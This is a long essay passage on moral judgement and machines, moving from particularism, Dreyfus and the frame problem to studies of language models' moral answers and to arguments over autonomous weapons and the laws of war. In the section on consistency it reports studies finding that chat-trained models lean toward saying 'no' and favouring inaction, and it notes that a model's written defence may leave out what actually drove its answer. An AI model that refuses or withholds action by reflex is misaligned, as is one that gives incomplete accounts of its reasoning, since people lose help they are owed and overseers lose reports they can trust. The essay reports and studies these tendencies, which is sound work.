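Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that morality doesn't depend on principles at all, because something that counts in favour of an action in one case may not do so in another. This view is known as particularism. If you borrow a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you no longer have any reason to return it to him, not even one outweighed by the library's claim.

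Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that principles can allow for this. Perhaps borrowing a book *from its rightful owner* is always a reason to return it. Dancy could look for a further exception, but it is hard to show that there will always be one. Brad Hooker makes the more practical objection that we would struggle to trust people who accepted no principles, because we couldn't predict what they would do. A school might sensibly give its nurse strict rules even if she would sometimes do better without them.

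### From philosophy to a prediction about AI

Early AI researchers mostly tried to produce intelligence by writing rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus in effect used Kant's regress to predict that this would fail outside narrow tasks. People usually notice which facts matter in a situation without consulting a rule. A program would need rules to pick out those facts, then more rules for applying the first ones, and so on.

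In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, which arises when a program uses logic to work out what an action will change. Programmers have to state that painting a block changes its colour, and also that it doesn't move the block, open the door or turn off the lights. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, they could need close to 100,000 statements about what doesn't change.

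Logicians later found more compact ways to do this, but philosophers saw a wider problem of how a machine could tell what is relevant without first considering everything. In 1984, Dennett illustrated it with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but does nothing because it is busy listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

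Dreyfus was largely right about programs built on hand-written rules. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense facts and rules without producing a system that had general common sense. Systems that learn from examples have done much better. A language model can explain what is wrong with pulling out the wagon, although nobody gave it a rule about bombs and wagons. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that learning systems didn't need explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared our needs and bodies. He seems to have underestimated how much a system could learn from text alone.

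The problem of relevance remains, though. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites research in which irrelevant parts of a prompt, such as its emotional tone, influenced the content of models' answers. Unlike Dennett's later robots, which considered too much and never acted, a language model answers, but its answer may depend on something that shouldn't matter.

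### Uncodifiable doesn't mean uncomputable

Even if nobody can state moral judgement as rules, a computer might still be able to produce it. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't write rules that would let a stranger pick him out of a crowd, and computers now recognise faces well. Mathematicians call a function computable if some finite procedure gives the right output for every input. Turing proved in 1936 that some functions are not computable, but nobody has proved that moral judgement is one of them.

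In one sense, moral judgement is trivially computable. The number of descriptions of up to, say, 10,000 words is finite. If each case described has a correct verdict, then some table pairs every description with its verdict, and a computer with enough memory could look up the answer. Nobody could write or store this table. The real difficulty is finding a program small enough to use and knowing that its verdicts are right.

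One way to look for such a program is to train a neural network, the kind of system behind language models. Developers compare its outputs with the ones they want and repeatedly adjust its weights, which may be billions of numbers, to reduce the difference. If they trained one on the decisions of thousands of school nurses, they wouldn't have to define "serious danger" or list the exceptions. Kant's regress wouldn't stop the network either, because it applies its weights only by multiplying and adding, which takes no judgement.

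A network's weights and arithmetic are also rules that someone without judgement could follow, like the man in Searle's room. If a network judged well, moral judgement would be codifiable in this very thin sense. But a trainee nurse couldn't learn anything from a list of billions of numbers, or use it to explain a decision. McDowell and Dancy were arguing against principles that people could state and live by, and a successful network wouldn't necessarily provide such principles.

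### What learning from examples leaves open

A network that learns from past verdicts learns what people decided, which may have been wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses an early system called MedEthEx, which learns from a medical ethicist. In cases such as a patient refusing treatment, she rates how strongly four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) bear on each possible response and indicates which response is right. The system then looks for a procedure that explains all her choices and applies it to new cases. At best, it approximates what that ethicist would advise, and it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree.

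Language models learn from far more people, but popular opinions can be wrong too. People also learn ethics from others, but they sometimes reject what they learned. A network might do something similar if it learned a general principle, such as treating like cases alike, and applied it where the people it learned from hadn't. If developers then scored its answer as a mistake, further training would push it back toward their view.

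Models don't always imitate people accurately either. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which 940 people and two older models rated 60 situations. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better, and bad actions as worse, than people did.

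Unfamiliar cases are another problem. Suppose a pupil tells the nurse that a chatbot has persuaded him to stop taking his insulin. She may never have heard of such a case, but she can see that he is in danger and that other pupils might be too. A network might generalise correctly from other cases of missed insulin, or it might treat the conversation as harmless because most conversations with chatbots are. Testing it on cases like the ones it learned from won't show which it will do. This is a reason to test machines in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't prove that they will fail, and people misjudge new situations too.

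Even a machine that judged every case correctly wouldn't be answerable for its decisions. If the nurse breaks a pupil's confidence, the pupil can demand to know why, and the nurse can defend her decision, apologise or lose her job. A language model can write a defence, but as the experiments with hints showed, it may leave out what led to its answer, and it can't lose a job over the decision. But this objection, like Weizenbaum's to computer judges, is about who should decide rather than how good the decisions would be.

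### How people rate models' moral advice

Several studies have tested models' moral judgement by asking people to rate it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them who had written each one. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly. But the human evaluations came from undergraduates, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to the way the model writes.

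Danica Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4o against a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that we should be skeptical of such results because the dilemmas are so difficult.

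The study, published in a journal in 2025, shows that many people find GPT-4o's advice convincing, but not that the advice is right. People can sometimes recognise good advice they wouldn't have thought of, but they may also prefer a fluent answer that confirms their beliefs to a wiser one that doesn't. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes one way to reduce the influence of style. In a pilot study with 20 of Appiah's dilemmas, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example before asking for its own.

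The dilemmas also come from letters, whose writers have already picked out what seems to matter. Much of practical wisdom is noticing what matters in the first place, as when a nurse sees a pupil flinch at the mention of his father.

### How consistent models' moral answers are

Researchers can find some mistakes without knowing the right answers, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies of this kind by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) considered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to favour doing nothing, than the people did.

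The group problems showed a similar pattern. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

The models also tended to answer "no". The researchers tested this with everyday dilemmas based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reversing the question, so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant, produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. In the last study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without chatbot training had neither. The training that makes models helpful and inoffensive may therefore cause the biases, although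 this comparison covered only one family of models.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering badly, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Answering "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second.

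On average, eight models answered "no" to both versions of 30% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the small model Gemma 3 12B. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6% and 25%. Larger models did better than smaller ones in each of the three families that Lee and colleagues compared. These rates overstate how common the pattern is, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played different kinds of moral philosopher. In a sample of the scenarios they left out, the average was about 12%. They also didn't test any people.

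Answering "no" twice isn't always a mistake, either. The driver might think the decision is the friend's to make, and that he should neither ask for the killing nor prevent it.

Lee and colleagues then gave the models different instructions. The table gives the average results for the eight models.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
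| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Imagine the reversed case before the final answer | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Stating a principle first made models somewhat more consistent, which suggests that principles can help even if they can't settle every case. It didn't help every model, though. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to both versions of 49% of the pairs without this step and 90% with it.

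A question's format can affect a model's moral judgement as much as its content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several such effects by running 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten newer models. When "yes" came first among the options and reasoning was off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"). About three-quarters of this bias came from the word "no" itself, and the rest from its position.

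GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang used the labels A and B and balanced their order and meaning, the model strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42, where 1 is the maximum). More reasoning reduced this to 0.22. Every model had at least one detectable bias in every setting, though Claude Opus 5's were all small when it used maximum reasoning.

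The models were much clearer when they could answer in their own words. Two other AI systems read these answers to identify each model's decision, and they agreed 99.3% of the time. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' separate numerical ratings of the same options (median 0.87). The newer models therefore seem to have fairly stable moral views that a forced "yes" or "no" can distort, so their contradictions are weaker evidence that they have no settled judgement. Stable views can still be wrong, however, and anyone who uses a model to make yes-or-no decisions will still get the distorted answers.

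### Could a machine be practically wise?

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that no machine could have practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could behave as well as a nice teenager with good habits. But a wise adult also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. In one of their examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day but could fulfil a lifelong wish by travelling to see the band Primus. A teenager might insist that promises must be kept, whereas an adult can weigh this one against the concert.

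Their main argument is about conflicts between values. A system might learn respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another, but something would have to determine which matters more when a hospital is short of beds. A third set of examples might do this, but they ask whether its results would need ranking too. They conclude that a machine can only follow rules or extend patterns in its training data, and that practical wisdom is a different ability from either.

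This is much like Kant's regress, and it applies to people too. People escape it by developing a sense of which value matters more in a given case, and Groff and Symons don't show that training couldn't produce a similar ability. Developers can train a model on verdicts about whole cases, in which people have already weighed the values against one another, instead of teaching it each value separately. Groff and Symons would say the model is still only extending a pattern. But Aristotle thought wisdom requires long experience of particular cases, so it isn't obvious that wise people are doing something entirely different.

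Their argument also applies best to older systems. They discuss Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot that learned to follow 19 rules but couldn't settle conflicts between them. In the geraniums example, a current language model would probably suggest asking someone else to water them.

Part of their conclusion is true by definition. They define practical wisdom as a power that nobody could turn into a program, so even a machine that always chose what a wise person would choose would lack it. They acknowledge that a Kantian or a utilitarian needn't accept their argument, and that it depends on a view of nature in which some powers don't operate in regular sequences, even probabilistic ones. Someone who thinks human brains follow regular laws would have to conclude that people lack practical wisdom too, or define it differently.

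Aristotle offers a better reason for doubt. He held that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good, which involves the right desires and feelings as well as the right choices. Groff and Symons largely set this aside when they allow that a machine without emotions could behave as a person with good habits would. If Aristotle is right, a machine that cared about nothing wouldn't be wise, even if it gave the school nurse excellent advice about her pupils.

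## Whether a decision to kill requires human judgement

Soldiers and commanders have to decide whom to kill, often quickly and with poor information. Autonomous weapon systems could take over some of these decisions. Many people would object even if the machines made fewer mistakes, because they think taking a life requires a kind of judgement that only a person can exercise.

Pope Leo XIV made this objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. He writes that moral judgement is more than calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, and concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". The US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes this passage in its commentary on war and AI. Leo accepts that instilling values in AI still matters, which is consistent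 with his objection because a system with no conscience can still behave better or worse.

We can write his argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing someone is permissible only on the basis of a moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. Therefore, people may not delegate lethal decisions to machines.

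The conclusion follows only if a moral judgement made in advance, about a whole class of targets, isn't enough. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon may already have made such a judgement. If so, the killing does rest on a moral judgement, even though the machine chose the target.

### A fresh decision for each death

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2016 chapter that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use force. He thought a machine "without morality or mortality" couldn't do justice to a decision as grave as killing, even if it was more accurate than people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has raised a similar concern. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, where or when, so it is hard to say they intended each attack.

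The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that armies have long used weapons and tactics that fail this test. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, searches for any submarine within range. During the Cold War, a deep-water mine called CAPTOR listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Soldiers also fire into areas where they think the enemy may be, without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller argues that autonomous weapons likewise don't decide anything but only carry out the targeting rules that people gave them, so a human has still decided to kill.

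This reply works better for a torpedo than for a machine that hunts for fighters in a town. An officer who releases a torpedo where the only submarines are hostile has already settled almost every question that matters, while an officer who sends the machine into a town leaves it to identify the fighters. Heller's description also fits older systems best. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, point out that engineers have to train AI weapons, not just program them, so nobody may have chosen the rule by which a weapon recognises an enemy.

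But armies already delegate such decisions to soldiers. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that deploying a robot isn't much different from deploying a soldier, because in both cases someone hands a task to an agent they don't directly control. A defender of the Pope's argument can answer that a soldier, unlike a machine, can make the moral judgement that the officer left open.

### Acting for the right reasons

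Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that technical progress would never overcome. One is that moral judgement can't be codified as rules, so no machine could exercise it. The philosopher Zac Cogley objects in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (The Gradient) that this argument relies on an outdated picture of AI, in which machines only follow written rules.

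Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When his country is invaded by a neighbour whose people mostly belong to that ethnicity, he eagerly joins the army and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He never breaks the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred. Purves and colleagues think there is something wrong with sending him to fight. They then consider a sociopath, who hates nobody but isn't moved by moral considerations, and think a machine would be like him. It might kill only people it was permissible to kill, but never *because* it was permissible.

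One reason not to send the racist is that he would probably break the rules as soon as he could get away with it. We are supposed to imagine that he never would, but this is hard to do. A bad motive doesn't usually make a right action wrong. For example, a surgeon who operates only to impress a colleague should still operate. The racist's hatred makes him a worse man, but it doesn't obviously wrong the invaders he shoots, since his comrades could permissibly have shot them.

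Purves and colleagues have a better reply, about policy. Every large army contains some sociopaths because recruiters can't identify them all. Deliberately filling an army with them would be worse, and a country that adopted autonomous weapons might be doing much the same.

Even so, they regard a machine's lack of moral reasons as only one serious consideration against using it. They accept that significant advantages over soldiers, such as making fewer mistakes, could outweigh this objection. So their argument doesn't support the Pope's conclusion that delegating lethal decisions is never permissible.

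Machines may one day have a conscience, which would make the third premise false. But a machine with a conscience might also have a claim not to be sent to war, because its makers would have created it to kill even though it would understand the value of life.

### What the target is owed

Other critics focus on what is owed to the person killed. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) builds on Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that we owe respect even to our enemies. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to someone must express an attitude to that person, not just to the situation. Sparing civilians does this by acknowledging their right not to be attacked. Sparrow suggests that when an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody stands in this relation to the person it kills.

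He then raises a difficulty for his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it could have the right attitude to the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it.

Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Societies differ over what counts as mutilating a corpse, but mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong even though the dead person feels nothing. Similarly, he argues, most people already think that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, so doing it expresses contempt. This is true even if a human pilot might have fired an identical missile, because the weapon the officer chose is the whole robot.

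Sparrow admits that this case is much weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might prefer, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban. As evidence of what people think, he cites a survey that found widespread hostility to killer robots. But people might be hostile because they expect robots to malfunction, which has nothing to do with respect. And if the insult depends on convention, it could disappear as people get used to the weapons.

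Heyns described the wrong as a loss of dignity. The target of a machine, he wrote, can't make even a hopeless appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heller thinks objections like this depend on a romantic picture of war in which most killing happens face to face. People beneath a high-altitude bomber can't appeal to its crew either. This is a good reply to Heyns's point about appeals, but the crew can still refuse to attack, which may save the people below even if they never learn of it.

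Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for an objection to autonomous weapons that doesn't also apply to long-distance weapons guided by people. They suggest that soldiers have a kind of contract with one another. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only by other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, so an army can't pass this permission to attack on to a machine.

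This would distinguish an autonomous weapon from a missile that a person guides to its target, but homing torpedoes seem to break the contract too. It is also unclear why soldiers would agree to these terms. A soldier trying to surrender might rather face a machine that holds its fire until the situation is clear than a frightened nineteen-year-old who shoots too soon.

### Who answers for a mistake

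In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The programmers might have been unable to foresee what it would do, the commander wouldn't have chosen the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow thought we owe it even to our enemies that someone answer for their deaths.

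Cogley disagrees that punishing a machine makes no sense. He argues in The Gradient that robots will sometimes confuse combatants with civilians, so useful ones would have to recognise when people blamed them and respond appropriately. But a robot that improved after criticism might only be learning, as a spam filter does when someone corrects it. Retraining the robot would give little comfort to a parent who wanted someone to answer for a child's death.

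Heller thinks that critics greatly exaggerate the gap and that, for criminal responsibility, there is no significant difference between a machine and a soldier. By 2016, Sparrow himself accepted that at least some of the weapons under development would probably have no agency, so they would only transmit their commanders' intentions. A state could also decide in advance who will answer for each weapon, much as a captain answers for a ship. This would give victims someone to hold to account, but it could mean blaming a person for something they could not have prevented.

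### Killing as a system

Renic and Schwarz are more concerned about what autonomous weapons would do to the people who work with them. They compare these weapons with earlier cases in which states sorted people into categories and killed them methodically. They place genocide at one extreme of a spectrum and don't claim that the weapons are morally equivalent to it. The American war in Vietnam is one of their less extreme examples. Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive who became defence secretary, relied heavily on numbers, above all the body count. Troops were under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and almost anyone in the loose clothes that Vietnamese villagers wore could be a suspect.

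They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how people come to take part in such killing. When an authority approves of killing, people stop feeling that the decision is theirs. When the work becomes routine, they have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right. They also come to see the victims as less than human.

Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons make all of this worse. A computer treats a person as a target if data about them fit a pattern. An operator with seconds to respond tends to trust the computer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Renic and Schwarz see signs of the same problem in the US drone programme, which Barack Obama later said was becoming too easy to use.

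This is a good reason to doubt that keeping a person in the process is enough to protect anyone. It is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would be worse than what armies do now. People chose the targets in Vietnam, and mostly in the drone programme too, so one could conclude that people are the problem. Renic and Schwarz would answer that a system without the soldier still involves people, because someone has to decide what the machine is for and how many mistakes are acceptable. People may also accept mistakes more easily when they never see them.

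### The case for the machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that critics compare machines with soldiers who behave much better than real ones. He often cites a 2006 US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq.

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
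| I would report a member of my unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

These figures measure attitudes, which people don't always act on. About 10% of those surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. But the answers about reporting other people are particularly worrying, because an army can't correct abuses it never hears about.

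Arkin thinks robots could do better for several reasons. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure that someone is an enemy. It doesn't get frightened or angry, and it could have better sensors and combine information faster. It also needn't share the human tendency to see what one expects. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system showed the plane climbing, but members of the crew, who expected an attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

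Heller uses decades of psychological research to argue, similarly, that real soldiers have biases and physical limits, which matter most when they are in danger. Critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Many critics also value soldiers' compassion. Heller responds that soldiers don't need compassion to obey the laws of war, that anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion itself can lead to bad decisions. He also doubts that most soldiers think about the gravity of killing while doing it. One American infantryman in Iraq told a reporter that killing people was like squashing an ant, and that afterwards you went to get some pizza.

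Another defence draws on virtue ethics, which focuses on character. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argue that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers the burden of killing. That would lower their risk of moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from doing something one believes is wrong. The argument works even if the machines can't solve difficult ethical problems. But virtue ethics can also support the opposite conclusion. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, so officers who left every hard decision to a machine would get little practice at making them.

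These arguments are mostly about what machines could do, so they support developing the weapons more than using them now. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues similarly that we have strong moral reasons to continue the research and shouldn't ban the weapons yet. Wendell Wallach, a critic writing for the technology think tank IEET, says that even Arkin proposes using them only in tightly constrained settings with effective human oversight.

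Sparrow agrees that machines could be reliable in some settings. There are few civilians in a submarine battle, and a tank usually looks different from a car, even on radar. Identifying legitimate targets is much harder in a town. In some places, men who aren't fighters carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a badly wounded soldier lying alone may look like one waiting in ambush. Arkin has suggested that a human operator could monitor a robot's ethical reasoning and step in when necessary, and other writers that the robot could ask for help with hard cases. Sparrow replies that recognising a hard case takes as much judgement as resolving it. He thought a machine would need human-level intelligence to make such judgements. Machines have become far better at interpreting scenes since he wrote, but a system could describe a scene well and still misjudge who is a threat.

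Sparrow also denies that it is enough for machines to do better than soldiers. He points out that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. But a general choosing between two otherwise similar units should send the one that will kill fewer civilians, and making that choice doesn't excuse anyone. Arkin would say the same about choosing machines.

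Some writers add that civilians might prefer the more accurate weapon. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two ways of being put in danger haven't freely consented to either. He is right about consent, but the civilians' preference is still evidence about which option is less bad for them.

### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None* (2018), former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes how his team kept watch from a hilltop near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in 2004. A girl of five or six walked slowly around them with two goats, glancing at them often. The team later realised that a chirping sound they had heard came from a radio, and that she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left.

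Scharre says that when the team later discussed how to handle a similar situation, nobody suggested shooting her. Yet he thinks the laws of war would have allowed it, because scouting for fighters counts as taking part in the fighting. He concludes that a robot built to attack every lawful target would have killed her.

The example shows that legal permission isn't enough to make a killing right. It is less persuasive as evidence that machines can't make this decision, because an engineer could easily forbid a robot to shoot young children. It is harder to foresee which rules the robot will need. The soldiers could decide what to do about the girl without anyone having anticipated her case, but an engineer might not think of the rule until such a case arose, and the next one might involve a boy of fifteen or a child carrying something that could be a bomb.

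But their restraint also depended on who they were. Other soldiers, including some of those who told the army that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, might have acted differently. The team were also lucky to survive. If the fighters had killed them, sparing the girl would still have been right, but none of them could have told the story. A robot in their place would have had less reason to shoot, because it wouldn't have had a life to protect.

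### Petrov and the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar hadn't detected anything. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

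Petrov used judgement when he considered whether the warning made sense instead of just passing it on, and people often cite him as proof that humans should control nuclear weapons. But a calculation could have supported the same decision. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system never missed an attack but gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm was real would be only about 1%. The designers could have built this reasoning into the system, along with a check against the radar. Petrov contributed doubt about the system itself, which the system had no means of supplying.

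Luck played a large part too. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, so another officer might have reported an attack. That might not have led to war, since his superiors would have decided whether to retaliate. Petrov also had several minutes to decide, while some operators of autonomous weapons would have seconds.

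We remember Petrov because he was right. The crew of the Vincennes also trusted their own interpretation over their computer, and they killed 290 people. To know whether people make better decisions than machines, we would need to count how often each is wrong when they disagree, and a few famous cases aren't enough to estimate that.

### What better machines would change

Better machines would answer some of these objections but not others. The table also shows what else each objection would condemn.

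| Objection | Would a more accurate machine answer it? | What else would it condemn? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine mistakes civilians for fighters | Yes | Landmines and careless soldiers |
| It doesn't act for moral reasons | No | Sending soldiers who kill from hatred or feel nothing |
| Nobody chose the particular target | No | Mines, homing torpedoes and firing into an area |
| Nobody is responsible for its mistakes | Partly, because there would be fewer of them | Any weapon whose users can't foresee what it will do |
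| Using it shows contempt for the enemy | No | Whatever else people regard as contemptuous |
| It makes killing routine | No, and trust in it might grow | Body counts and some drone campaigns |
| It makes war easier to start | No, it would make the problem worse | Drones, missiles and high-altitude bombing |

Heller is most persuaded by the last objection, that voters have less reason to oppose a war if their country can fight it without losing its own soldiers. He adds that weapons which also killed fewer civilians would make going to war even easier. But he regards this as an objection to modern warfare in general, since most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

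An objection can still be sound if it also condemns a weapon that armies already use. People may have been wrong to accept that weapon, and Sparrow notes that the comparison with landmines might make us more uneasy about mines rather than less uneasy about robots. But the main complaint about mines is that they can't tell a soldier from a farmer, and better machines could correct that fault.

Purves and colleagues consider a mine that could tell the difference, and they accept that it would be a moral improvement in this respect. But their argument about reasons counts against the improved mine and not against an ordinary one, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. That is hard to accept when we think about the farmer. A machine's lack of moral reasons seems to matter much less than whom it kills, at least when the alternative is a weapon that makes no choice.

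Replacing a soldier with a machine also removes someone who could refuse an order. Some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd even when their own government orders it. A government whose weapons never refused would need fewer people to agree before it could kill. This objection doesn't depend on soldiers usually judging well, and more accurate machines wouldn't answer it. It would be answered only if machines could refuse such orders too, and buyers might not want machines that did.

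## Human judgement in the rules and practice of war

The laws of war require commanders to answer certain questions before they attack, though they don't require a soldier to have a conscience. Some of these questions are factual, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. Others require someone to weigh one thing against another, and a machine that was good at answering the factual questions might be bad at this.

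Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, is the fullest statement of these rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts that distinction and proportionality bind its forces. The protocol adds a duty to take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone films a lorry parked outside a bakery at eight in the morning, and intelligence officers believe that fighters are using it to move rockets. Before attacking it, a commander has to work through the questions in the table. Here, classification means deciding which category something belongs to, and evaluation means deciding how much something matters.

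| Step | Question | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | Is this the lorry that carries the rockets? | Classification |
| Distinction (objects) | Does it contribute to military action, and would destroying it now bring a definite military advantage? | Classification, then evaluation |
| Distinction (people) | Are the people nearby fighters, civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering? | Classification |
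| Expected harm | How many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure? | Prediction |
| Proportionality | Would that harm be excessive relative to the advantage? | Evaluation |
| Precautions | Would a smaller bomb, a later hour or a warning reduce the harm, and is it feasible? | Prediction, then evaluation |
| Until impact | Has anything changed that means the attack must stop? | Classification, then evaluation again |

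Deciding who may be attacked can be difficult. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a baker who helped load rockets last week has normally regained it once he is back at work. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one, but deciding how much doubt rules out an attack is itself partly a matter of judgement.

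Proportionality is a different kind of problem because the law provides no formula for weighing the destruction of rockets against the deaths of bakery customers. The value of destroying the lorry depends on the commander's plans and on what the rockets would otherwise do. Two competent commanders could know the same facts and still disagree. This also makes it hard to train or test a machine for the task. Engineers can check a classifier against what the lorry turned out to be carrying, but they have no equivalent way to check whether the deaths were excessive.

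An army could give the machine a maximum number of civilian deaths, but a person would still have to choose the number. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The number determined who had to make the decision, not what the decision should be. (The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved all of them.)

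A commander can also evaluate an attack in advance. He might decide at seven o'clock that the lorry is worth destroying while the street is empty, then send an autonomous weapon to look for it. If the weapon finds the lorry after the bakery opens at eight, the street may no longer be empty. The longer the weapon searches, and the larger the area it covers, the less likely his decision is to fit what it finds.

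### An illustration of a very accurate classifier

Even the factual steps can go badly wrong when fighters are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people live in a district, 1 in 100 is a fighter, and a classifier correctly identifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians.

| | Number of people | Number flagged as fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 99 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 99 |

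The classifier flags 198 people, half of them civilians. This is the same base-rate problem as in the medical test, except that here a person wrongly flagged may be killed.

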